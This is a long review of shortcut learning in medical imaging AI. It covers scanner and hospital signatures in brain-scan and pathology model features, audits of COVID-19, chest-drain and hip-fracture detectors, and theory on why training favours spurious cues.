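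No clinical or demographic target (sex, age or autism diagnosis) scored above 0.41 at any depth of the three networks in the first group. The clinical scores peaked in the middle layers. At the last stage, whose output developers most often reuse, the highest clinical score was between 0.19 and 0.28.

Without the controls, a researcher could have concluded that pretraining on British scans had taught the brain-pretrained model to recognise scanners, and might have tried to fix the problem with cleaner training data. Relying on a single split could also have exaggerated the difference between the models. On one split, the brain-pretrained model predicted diagnosis at 0.241 in an early layer and the untrained one at 0.084, a difference of 0.157. Over 50 splits, the average difference was 0.023.

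Part of the site signal could come from differences between volunteers, since each site recruited its own. Rahbar cites Yamashita and colleagues, who scanned the same people at several sites and found that differences in equipment and recruitment were each about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study. ABIDE has no such repeat scans, so Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features and probed again. The site score in the deep layers kept at least 95% of its value, staying at 0.94 for the brain-pretrained model and falling from 0.98 to 0.93 for the untrained one. Differences in age, sex and diagnosis therefore explain little of the signal, although unrecorded differences, such as head movement, might explain more.

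Rahbar's scan preparation may also have raised the scores. Rahbar left the skull in, did not correct uneven brightness and did not align the heads to a template, because users often feed scans to these models in that state. Head position and the amount of visible neck could then help identify a site even at very low resolution. Studies that prepare scans more strictly might find a weaker signal.

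The checks follow those in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), which showed that networks can recognise patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans, something radiologists can't see in the images. Rahbar recounts that the confounders measured in the study did not explain the result, and that it held even when the images were heavily degraded. Human inspection is therefore a poor way to rule out hidden information, whether about race or the site.

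### What removing the site costs

Rahbar tried two ways to remove site information from the features. The first trains a linear classifier to predict the site, removes the directions in feature space that the classifier uses, and repeats the process on what remains. The second, ComBat, adjusts the average and spread of each feature at each site. At the last stage, the first method lowered the site score from 0.94 to 0.066, and ComBat lowered it to zero.

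Removing site effects did little to improve simple predictions. When Rahbar predicted sex at a site left out of training, balanced accuracy rose from 0.580 to 0.626 with the first method and to 0.616 with ComBat, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Removing the site directions did much more harm to segmentation, in which a model outlines the structures of the brain. When they were removed at all five stages of the network, the overlap with the reference outlines at new sites fell from 0.84 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect. For the hippocampus, it fell from 0.83 to 0.004. Removing the same number of random directions left the overall overlap at 0.83, so the loss did not come simply from having fewer dimensions. Rahbar concludes that the directions that encode the site also encode anatomy. However, Rahbar trained the part of the network that draws the outlines before removing any directions,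 so retraining it on the altered features might recover some of the loss.

### Tissue slides and the robustness index

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public collection with specimens from more than 140 institutions. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy and bias*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) reported that its pathology slides carry signatures of the institutions that submitted them, and that these signatures bias the measured accuracy of models.

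TCGA's source codes make this harder to study. Each code stands for one institution and one cancer type, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* notes, so a network that recognises the code has also identified the cancer type. A network could also narrow down the code just by recognising the organ, so a probe may predict the code partly from the organ rather than the institution. A fair test needs several cancer types from each institution and several institutions for each cancer type.

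*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) compared ten foundation models on 2,000 small image patches from TCGA. The patches covered five cancer types and five medical centres, though five of the 25 combinations of cancer type and centre were missing. A logistic regression probe identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%.

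To compare the two influences directly, they looked at which patches lie close together in feature space. For every patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and computed a robustness index:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts cover all patches. If 30 of the 50 neighbours typically share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, R is 0.75. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 had an index above 1 (1.2), and Phikon-v2 had the lowest (0.74). A value near 1 does not by itself show that a model's features are good, because features that contained no information would also score about 1. Two random patches in this dataset share a cancer type 21% of the time and a centre 21% of the time.

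De Jong and colleagues then tested whether the centre contributed to errors. They classified each patch by the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. Breast and colon cancer patches came from all five centres, so by chance a fifth of these neighbours should come from the patch's own centre. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from that centre. This is evidence that site information caused errors in the nearest-neighbour classifier, which can't reduce the weight of any part of the features. Logistic regression can give site information little weight, but it tended to fail on the same patches. This suggests that the centre affected it too, although some patches may be hard for any method.

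### PathoROB

Several of the same researchers later helped to build PathoROB, a public benchmark that measures how robust models are to differences between hospitals. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, it contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes. The team tested 20 foundation models and identified the hospital from their features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

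PathoROB uses a different version of the robustness index. The original counts a neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre on both sides of the ratio, which pulls the result towards 1. The new version ignores such neighbours, along with those that share neither. For a tumour patch from hospital A, it counts tumour patches from other hospitals (SO, for same biology and other centre) and non-tumour patches from hospital A (OS):

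RI = SO / (SO + OS)

This index runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the point of balance, so its values aren't comparable with the earlier ones. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites a range of 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models and a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data. Models trained on images paired with text reports also did comparatively well, according to BIFOLD.

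The index depends heavily on the test images. Filiot and colleagues reported that Phikon-v2 scored 0.768 on oesophageal cancer but 0.019 on Camelyon, the lymph-node images from the five Dutch hospitals. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) also found that many patches drop out of the calculation because they have no informative neighbour among the few that the index examines. On Camelyon, only 10% to 46% of patches counted, depending on the model, so the index compared models on different patches.

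Their alternative gives every patch a score. It takes the average distance to the five nearest patches of each informative kind, d(SO) and d(OS), and computes:

margin = (d(OS) − d(SO)) / (d(OS) + d(SO))

A positive margin means the matching tissue from other hospitals is closer. On Camelyon, the median margin was positive for 13 of the 20 pathology models tested. But the hospital dominated for some patches in every model, from 9% with GenBio-PathFM to 99% with Hibou-L.

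Grisi and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a model pretrained on everyday images. A nearest-neighbour probe on its features identified the Camelyon hospitals with a balanced accuracy of 91%, compared with 91% to 100% for the pathology models. This agrees with Rahbar's result for brain scans, although DINOv2 isn't an untrained control. Much of the site information is in the images, and a model can capture it without training on pathology slides.

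### Attempts to improve the features

Several groups have tried to make existing pathology models less sensitive to the site by fine-tuning them, which means briefly continuing their training with a new objective. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten models and raised the average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, automatic clusters of Phikon-v2's Camelyon features had an agreement score of 0.46 with the hospital and 0.00 with the presence of cancer, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Afterwards the scores were 0.01 and 0.67, and none of these hospitals had supplied data for the fine-tuning. The older Phikon improved much less on Camelyon, where its robustness index rose from 0.011 to 0.244. The preprint doesn't describe the training recipe, so people outside the company can't easily check the method.

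*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* presents a full training method called SPECTRA and applies it to seven models. Using the matched PLISM images, training pulls each tile's features towards those of the same spot in another stain-scanner combination and away from those of other spots in that combination. Since all the candidates share one stain and scanner, recognising them doesn't help the model find the match. The average PathoROB index rose for every model, by 0.048 to 0.366. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers also used the index to choose which version of each model to keep.

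In the same experiments, performance on a tissue classification task drawn from TCGA fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points in those 20. The models may have lost a shortcut that had inflated their earlier scores, or they may have lost useful biological information. The experiments can't distinguish the two. Calibration error also rose for four of the seven models.

Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained a small add-on to a foundation model with strongly altered images and reported fewer signs of dataset-specific information, so fine-tuning the whole model may not always be necessary. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, tested seven models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Foundation models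 were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

### Readable site information without a shortcut

Models can perform well on new data even when a probe can easily identify an image's source from their features. Before Rahbar removed any site information, a segmentation network trained on only two sites reached an overlap of 0.84 at sites left out of training, despite the strong site signal in its features. The reference outlines came from software designed to tolerate scanner differences, which may have helped.

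Ebbert and Della Corte found that the slide a patch came from could also be predicted from model features. They tested seven models on nine prostate slides from nine patients, all from one Dutch hospital. Accuracy was 81% to 90%, compared with 11% by chance. Slide identity was easiest to predict from the features of HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue. HistoEncoder also graded cancer most accurately on slides left out of training, at 60% compared with 47% to 52% for the others. This result goes against the idea that models whose features reveal more about the source always transfer worse, although nine slides are very few and slide identity includes real differences between patients.

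Grisi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen features while increasing the association between hospital and diagnosis in the training data from none to complete. Models whose features grouped more by hospital generally lost more accuracy as the association strengthened. The rank correlation between a model's median margin and its resistance to this loss was 0.88 to 0.93 at hospitals represented in training, and 0.64 to 0.85 at others. Features that group strongly by hospital therefore make a shortcut more likely when hospital and diagnosis are associated in the training data.

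Even when a model's features encode the site, its final classifier may give that information little weight. The disease classifiers of Kim and colleagues, for example, made almost no linear use of patient sex, although the features encoded it strongly. A diagnostic model could use site information that a probe can read as a shortcut, but showing that it does requires testing its predictions.

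## Audits that identified the cues models were using

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these groups took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their other images from another, so any consistent difference between the collections, even a style of lettering, predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and looked for the cues that the networks had learned.

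### COVID-19 detectors

The team built two datasets, the first of which copied the published designs. Dataset I took its COVID-19 images from GitHub-COVID, a set of 408 X-rays from 262 patients that volunteers had gathered from journal figures and websites. Its images without COVID-19 came from the same NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays that Zech and colleagues used. Dataset II was meant to be cleaner, with all its images from the Valencia region of Spain. BIMCV-COVID-19+ supplied 1,596 COVID-19 images from several hospitals, and PadChest supplied 96,270 images without COVID-19 from a single hospital. Other researchers later used variational autoencoders to search the same COVID-19 data for shortcuts.

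The networks trained on Dataset I did well on held-out images from that dataset but lost about half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. DeGrave and colleagues checked whether network size caused the drop, but simpler models had the same problem. They also checked whether differences in labeling caused it. Journal figures tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look clear. The gap remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

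These checks don't rule out acquisition shift, which can ruin a network's performance even if the network hasn't learned a shortcut, as the Spanish experiment with Fujifilm and General Electric machines suggests. The loss of performance is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than the team's next step, in which they identified particular cues and changed them.

### Finding the cues and changing them

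A saliency map is a heatmap of how much each pixel influenced a model's score. The values usually come from the gradient, which, as *RoentMod* explains, measures how much the output would change if the pixel's value changed. DeGrave and colleagues used a refinement called Expected Gradients, which compares the image x with reference images x′, here training images without COVID-19. For pixel i, the value is:

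φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

The program picks a random reference image and a random α between 0 and 1, and blends the reference with the image being explained in that proportion. It computes the gradient of the score f with respect to each pixel of the blend, multiplies it by the difference between the two original images at that pixel, and averages the results over many draws. A pixel gets a high value if it differs from the references and the score is sensitive to it.

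Some of the maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. But many highlighted the left and right markers, which had different styles in the two collections, or the arrows and other annotations found only in the GitHub images. Others highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use these areas to assess COVID-19, and DeGrave and colleagues think these areas reflect how patients were positioned.

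The team also trained a CycleGAN, a pair of image generators. One edits X-rays without COVID-19 to resemble those with it, and the other does the reverse. Training penalises the pair if an image that passes through both doesn't return to its original state, which discourages unnecessary changes. The generators changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

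A generator learns how two sets of images differ, whether or not a classifier uses those differences. DeGrave and colleagues therefore tested the edited images on their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class. The edits must have changed much of what the classifiers relied on, but this test can't separate the effect of changes to the markers from that of changes to the lungs.

To test the markers' effect, the team swapped them between one COVID-19 image and one image without COVID-19. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing them by about 280. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that none lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's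 score more. In another test, moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700.

The swaps prove that the networks used the markers and shoulder position in those images, but they don't measure how much average performance depended on either cue.

### Why data from one region did not help

Networks trained on the Valencian images also did well on test images from their own dataset and poorly on the other dataset. The two Spanish collections came from the same region and research team but covered different hospitals and periods, and imaging methods may have changed over that time. All the COVID-19 images came from one collection and all the others from the second, so a network could still do well by telling the collections apart.

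Some cues were also present in both datasets. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in either one, and the difference in patient positioning appeared in both. A network could therefore keep part of its external AUC by using a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they inferred it without measuring how much of the remaining external performance came from shortcuts.

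In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues ran a similar test with stricter precautions. They avoided images extracted from journal articles and compared COVID-19 with other kinds of pneumonia, which are harder to tell apart from COVID-19 than healthy lungs are. They also cropped each image to a box around the lungs to remove most of the lettering in the corners. The table shows the AUCs for two training sets, each with one source per diagnosis.

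| COVID-19 images | Pneumonia images | AUC on the same sources | AUC on new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany | NIH, United States | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| BIMCV-COVID-19+, Spain | PadChest, Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

Taking images of both diagnoses from one region helped, but a large gap remained, as DeGrave and colleagues had found. A network that fails to recognise disease on new images should score about 0.5. The network that scored 0.38 ranked other pneumonia above COVID-19 more often than not, so it had probably learned a cue that was associated with the opposite diagnosis in the new images. The cue may have been image processing, since the Hannover images were unprocessed.

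Ben Ahmed and colleagues then continued training the first network on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert, and its accuracy on those two sources improved. They suggest that this helped the network ignore cues specific to a source. But each new source again supplied only one diagnosis, so the network may have learned to tell the two apart. The team made heatmaps with another method, Grad-CAM, to see what the network was using, but the results were inconclusive.

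### What saliency maps miss

A saliency map can reveal a cue that occupies a small part of the image. *CLARiTy* (2025) cites work by Baltruschat and colleagues in which Grad-CAM saliency maps revealed that a network associated chest drains with pneumothorax. Saliency maps work less well for contrast, zoom or noise, which affect the whole image.

The reason is that Expected Gradients gives pixels values that add up to the difference between the image's score and the average score of the references. Suppose this difference is 2 and the image has 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If the model relies on a marker of 20 by 20 pixels, 400 pixels share the 2, averaging 0.005 each, and the marker stands out as a bright patch. If the model relies on overall brightness, a million pixels share the 2, averaging 0.000002 each, and no region stands out. The colours can make this worse. DeGrave and colleagues coloured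 pixels by rank within the image, so some pixels look important on every map, however small their values.

A diffuse cue can also produce a map that looks reassuring. Zoom changes where the ribs and the edges of the lungs fall, so a model that relies on zoom may produce a map that highlights anatomy. DeGrave and colleagues note that methods such as Expected Gradients mathematically guarantee that important pixels are marked as important. But the guarantee doesn't cover which property of those pixels mattered, so a map could highlight a lung whether the model detects a shadow or the scanner's contrast setting.

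Experiments support these doubts. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artificial cues to training images to produce models known to rely on them, then tested saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't already know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency methods also sometimes indicated a shortcut in models that didn't use one.

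Some saliency maps barely depend on the model. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2020) tested eight saliency methods by replacing a model's learned weights with random ones, which should change any map that explains the model. Five methods failed on one dataset and two failed on another. People also have trouble reading maps of diffuse features. In a study described in the review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), participants could easily use the maps when a single object determined an image's class, but less easily when the whole scene did.

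Hiding part of the image is a more direct test. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained a network on full PadChest images to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Its AUC was 0.86 when they blacked out the lungs and 0.47 when they blacked out everything else. The network may partly have been using the fluid itself, because a mask that follows the outline of the lungs can leave out the fluid beside them. When they left a rectangle around the lungs visible, the AUC rose to 0.91. But a network trained and tested on images with that rectangle removed still had an AUC of at least 0.85. To run this test, an auditor needs to know where the disease should be but doesn't need to suspect a particular cue. The test doesn't identify the cue, though, and it can't rule out a diffuse cue that is also present inside the lungs.

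### Chest drains

Comparing a model's performance across groups of patients can expose a shortcut without a saliency map. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the chest drain problem this way, after a radiologist reviewed a network's mistakes. They call this review error auditing, and it depends on the auditor noticing what the mistakes have in common. The effect extended beyond the AUC to the positive predictive value (the share of positive predictions that are correct), which was 0.90 for cases with a drain and 0.60 for cases without one.

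The team also tried to find the problem automatically, using an algorithm that clustered the pneumothorax cases by the similarity of their internal features. In a cluster with many errors, only 17% of the cases had a drain, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. The algorithm had no information about drains, but a person would still have to look at the images to see what separated the clusters. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method did not clearly separate images with metal implants from the rest.

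In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues repeated the drain comparison with a network trained on CheXpert. Each test set had 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without, and the sets differed only in the share of pneumothorax cases with a drain. The table gives the average AUCs for the largest training set.

| Tested on | No cases with a drain | Half with a drain | All with a drain |
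|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (internal) | 0.767 | 0.810 | 0.847 |
| NIH (external) | 0.655 | 0.744 | 0.811 |

The external results show how a shortcut can hide a failure to generalise. The network's AUC was 0.112 lower on the NIH images than on CheXpert when no case had a drain, but only 0.036 lower when every case had one, meaning that doctors had already treated those patients.

Every image with a drain in these test sets also showed pneumothorax, so the comparison can't measure how often a drain causes a false alarm. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, included images with a drain but no pneumothorax. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and medical text. On NIH images, its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller difference.

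The smaller gap might mean that MedCLIP relies less on drains, but the drain labels are too unreliable to be sure. Software labelled the drains in images without pneumothorax, and it missed a drain in three of the five images that the team inspected. Pedersen and colleagues also cite *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), in which all six CLIP-based models did better on X-rays with drains.

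### Hip fractures and hospital workflow

Badgeley and colleagues tested a group of possible cues at once. Hospital variables predicted hip fractures better than their image network did, and the researchers could also detect many of these variables from the X-rays. Using the same image features, they identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUC of 0.79.

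To test whether the fracture network depended on such information, the team kept all 207 test images with a fracture and varied the fracture-free images used for comparison. In the matched sets, they paired each fracture image with the most similar remaining image from a patient without a fracture, based on the recorded variables. After matching, these variables no longer distinguished the two groups, but the presence of a fracture still did.

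| How the team chose images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including falls and pain | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last result has a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the network had no detectable ability to recognise fractures once the other variables were equal. Matching the patients only on age and sex, as a fairness check might, would have shown almost no change in performance.

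The network was also poorly equipped to learn what a fracture looks like. Its training set had only 572 fracture images. The team had shrunk every X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, and the final classifier received only ten numbers per image, so the details of a thin crack could easily have been lost.

Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a stronger model, which Gale and colleagues had trained in Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That model cropped the X-ray to the hip joint, worked at a much higher resolution and was trained on about twice as many images. Badgeley's team had fewer variables to match on in Adelaide, so an unrecorded cue could still have helped the model. But the result shows that a network can detect hip fractures without relying on the cues they tested.

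### Beans, beer and knee X-rays

In a 2024 audit published in *Scientific Reports*, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient ate refried beans or drank beer, a task with no plausible medical basis. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that the team did not attribute the results to chance.

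Diet varies by region, so the networks could have predicted it from differences between clinics and machines. But when the team removed variables such as the manufacturer and the site, the networks picked up other patterns. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, published by the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, describes the attempts to remove the biases as only marginally successful. The networks could also learn to predict the year of an X-ray. Correcting for known confounders may therefore leave a model with enough other cues to make the prediction.

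The 0.73 for beer may not come entirely from equipment. Men and women may differ in how often they drink beer, and their knees differ in size and shape, so a network could do better than chance from anatomy alone. Hill and colleagues caution that a network's ability to learn a variable such as the year doesn't prove that it uses that variable for another task. Their saliency maps would not have shown whether it does. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* notes that the network produced maps for the bean task too, although there was nothing about beans to find.

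### How common shortcuts are

These audits can't establish how many medical imaging models use shortcuts, because the researchers mostly chose cases in which they expected to find one. DeGrave and colleagues recreated a design with nearly the worst possible confounding, and the researchers in the knee study deliberately gave their networks an absurd task. The drain studies repeatedly use the NIH and CheXpert collections, so their agreement is weak evidence about other hospitals. Estimating a rate would require testing a representative sample of models for the same cues, and the estimate would still omit any cue that nobody had thought to test.

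Ben Ahmed and colleagues list 12 COVID-19 papers that took their pneumonia or healthy images from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average. A network could have separated the two groups by rib cage size. They think this probably happened, but they did not test the models.

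## Why training favours shortcuts: theory and controlled experiments

Relying on a shortcut may be the best solution to the problem a network was trained on. Suppose half the patients in a dataset have a disease, and each scan contains two cues. A sign of the disease in the lung gives the right diagnosis for 80% of patients at every hospital. A trace of the scanner matches the diagnosis for 95% of patients in the training data, because most sick patients were scanned on one machine. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the diagnosis, so among patients with the same diagnosis, one cue doesn't help predict the other.

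The best possible classifier weighs each cue by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the cue is right:

disease sign: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

scanner cue: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

When the cues agree, their log-odds add up to 4.33, a probability of about 99%. When they conflict, the classifier subtracts the smaller log-odds from the larger and gives the diagnosis indicated by the scanner cue a probability of about 83%. Its diagnosis therefore always matches the scanner cue.

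| | Internal test | Hospital where scanner and disease are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with both cues | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy with the disease sign alone | 80% | 80% |
| AUC with both cues | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| AUC with the disease sign alone | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The AUC at the second hospital stays above chance because the network still uses the disease sign to rank patients with the same scanner cue. On the training data, the average cross-entropy loss is 0.16 with both cues and 0.50 with the disease sign alone, so minimising the loss pushes the network towards using the scanner cue.

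A million extra scans from the same source wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of 2.94 more precise. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) argues more generally that even a model with no error on its biased training data would reflect the bias. Data with a weaker link between scanner and diagnosis could help. If the scanner cue matched the diagnosis for fewer than 80% of patients, the best classifier would follow the disease sign whenever the cues conflicted, although the scanner would still affect its scores until the match fell to 50%.

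### Where the association comes from

Scanner and label can be associated for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Castro and colleagues distinguish between differences in how the data arise, how people label them and how people select them.

One way to tell whether an image causes its label is to ask whether editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing a scan would not change a biopsy result, so in that case the disease causes the image. Editing the scan would change the outline that a radiologist draws around a tumour, so the image causes that label. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

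When the disease causes the image, a hospital's patients and equipment cause differences in how common the disease is, how it appears in the body and how the scanner images it. If only the frequency of disease differs, developers can correct for it by weighting each training case by its label's frequency at the new hospital divided by that label's frequency in the training data. They can partly correct for scanner differences by aligning images and standardising brightness. Castro and colleagues see no way, without strong assumptions, to correct for differences in how the disease appears in the body.

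Looser labelling rules at one hospital can also link its scanner to the label, even if its patients are no sicker than those at other hospitals. Reweighting cannot fix this, and someone may have to relabel part of the data.

Selection effects arise when the decision to include a scan depends on the scan itself or its label. If curators reject blurred images regardless of diagnosis, the relation between image and label does not change. If they select by diagnosis alone, the result resembles a difference in disease frequency, and developers can cause this themselves by balancing the classes for training. Selecting on both can create an association that was absent from the original scans. Suppose half the scans are grainy among both sick and healthy patients. If a curator keeps every diseased scan but only the sharp healthy ones, every grainy scan in the resulting dataset shows disease.

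### Cues that are easier to learn

The two-cue calculation accounts only for how well each cue predicts the label. Real networks also tend to rely on cues that are easier to learn, which is called simplicity bias. A scanner cue that is easier to learn than the disease sign can therefore become a shortcut even when both predict the label equally well.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several cues each predicted the label perfectly. They counted a cue as simpler if a boundary using that cue alone needed fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. Each picture in their image dataset joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a zero and a car in one class and a one and a truck in the other. To find out which half a trained network used, they shuffled one half at a time among the test images. Shuffling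 the digits reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs made essentially no difference.

In some of their artificial datasets, networks relied only on the simplest cue even when it was less predictive. In one, the simple cue allowed at most 95% accuracy, while harder cues allowed 100%. Unlike in the two-cue example, the shortcut here also reduces accuracy on the internal test.

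In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a cue's predictivity from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Even the best classifier relies partly on an informative shortcut, so they subtracted that optimal reliance from the network's and called the difference shortcut bias. In one experiment, the true feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. The networks were clearly biased towards the shortcut, and deeper networks were more biased. In a related comparison, networks with nonlinear layers were more biased than linear ones.

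They also derived a rule for a simplified model of a wide nonlinear network with one hidden layer. Let μ be the distance of a feature's class averages from the midpoint between them, and a the strength of its signal in the input. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product:

a × μ

With normally distributed features, a predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and 85% to μ = 1.04. The less predictive feature therefore dominates once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong as the other's. A linear network has no such bias. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not a reliable estimate of its size, because the derivation uses several approximations and the difference in sensitivity appears only in a ninth-order derivative.

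The size of a cue in the image also affects how much a network relies on it. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, and it was biased towards the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the label better. On photographs of birds, the network relied on the background more than the best classifier would, and shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds in unusual surroundings. Scanner processing affects every pixel, so by this reasoning a site signature should be very easy for a network to use.

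### How far the evidence goes

Most of this evidence comes from purpose-built datasets. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their results hold more widely, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures of the bias all depended on carefully controlled datasets. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves that the bias exists in networks with one hidden layer when a straight boundary can separate the classes. It also reports that, on two collections of real photographs, such networks depended on only a few directions in the input. This supports a preference for simple solutions, but it doesn't show that the networks ignore the complex cues entirely.

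*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) disputes the claim that networks ignore the photographs entirely. It returns to the digits and photographs, examines the most important components inside the networks, and reports that networks generally do respond to the photographs. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that simpler or more strongly correlated shortcuts slowed the learning of the true features, but networks could still learn those features fully, in a separate part of the network, and the shortcut remained afterwards. A medical network might therefore contain a usable disease sign while its final layer relies on the scanner, in which case retraining only that layer could help.

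A simple cue can also be the right one. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) proposes a way to suppress simple features, but acknowledges that in some datasets these features are the best and least biased predictors. For instance, a large pool of fluid beside the lung is easy to see and is a genuine finding.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) argues that a spurious feature harms performance on new data only if it is easier to learn than the true features. This condition is probably too narrow. In the two-cue example, the scanner cue is more predictive, so a network with enough data should learn to use it even if it is harder to extract.

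Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the trade-off by treating training as data compression. An ideal learner picks the model with the lowest total cost in bits:

total cost = bits to describe the model + N × extra bits per label

N is the number of training images, and the extra bits measure how much worse the model's predictions are than the best possible ones. In the two-cue example, using the scanner as well as the disease sign saves 0.49 bits per image. If describing how to recognise the scanner took 10,000 bits (an invented figure), the ideal learner would ignore the scanner up to about 20,000 images and use it beyond that, so more data of the same kind would create the shortcut.

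The opposite happens if the shortcut is simple and the disease sign is complex but more predictive. Networks then favour the shortcut when the dataset is small and switch to the disease sign once it is large enough. Whether more data helps therefore depends on which cue predicts better in the training data. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks switched cues in the order the theory predicts. But we can't estimate from digits how many scans a network would need to learn a real site signature.

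### Adding a second hospital

Developers often add data from another hospital, which changes the kind of data as well as the amount, in the hope that their models will transfer better. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less* with four public chest X-ray datasets: MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest. For each of nine labels, they compared networks trained on one dataset with networks trained on that dataset plus a second. This gave 108 comparisons, all made on held-out images from both hospitals.

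The researchers measured worst-group accuracy. Each test set has four groups, the sick and the healthy patients at each of two hospitals, and worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Adding training data from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though that hospital was one of the two in the test set. When the researchers kept the total number of training images fixed, adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of comparisons.

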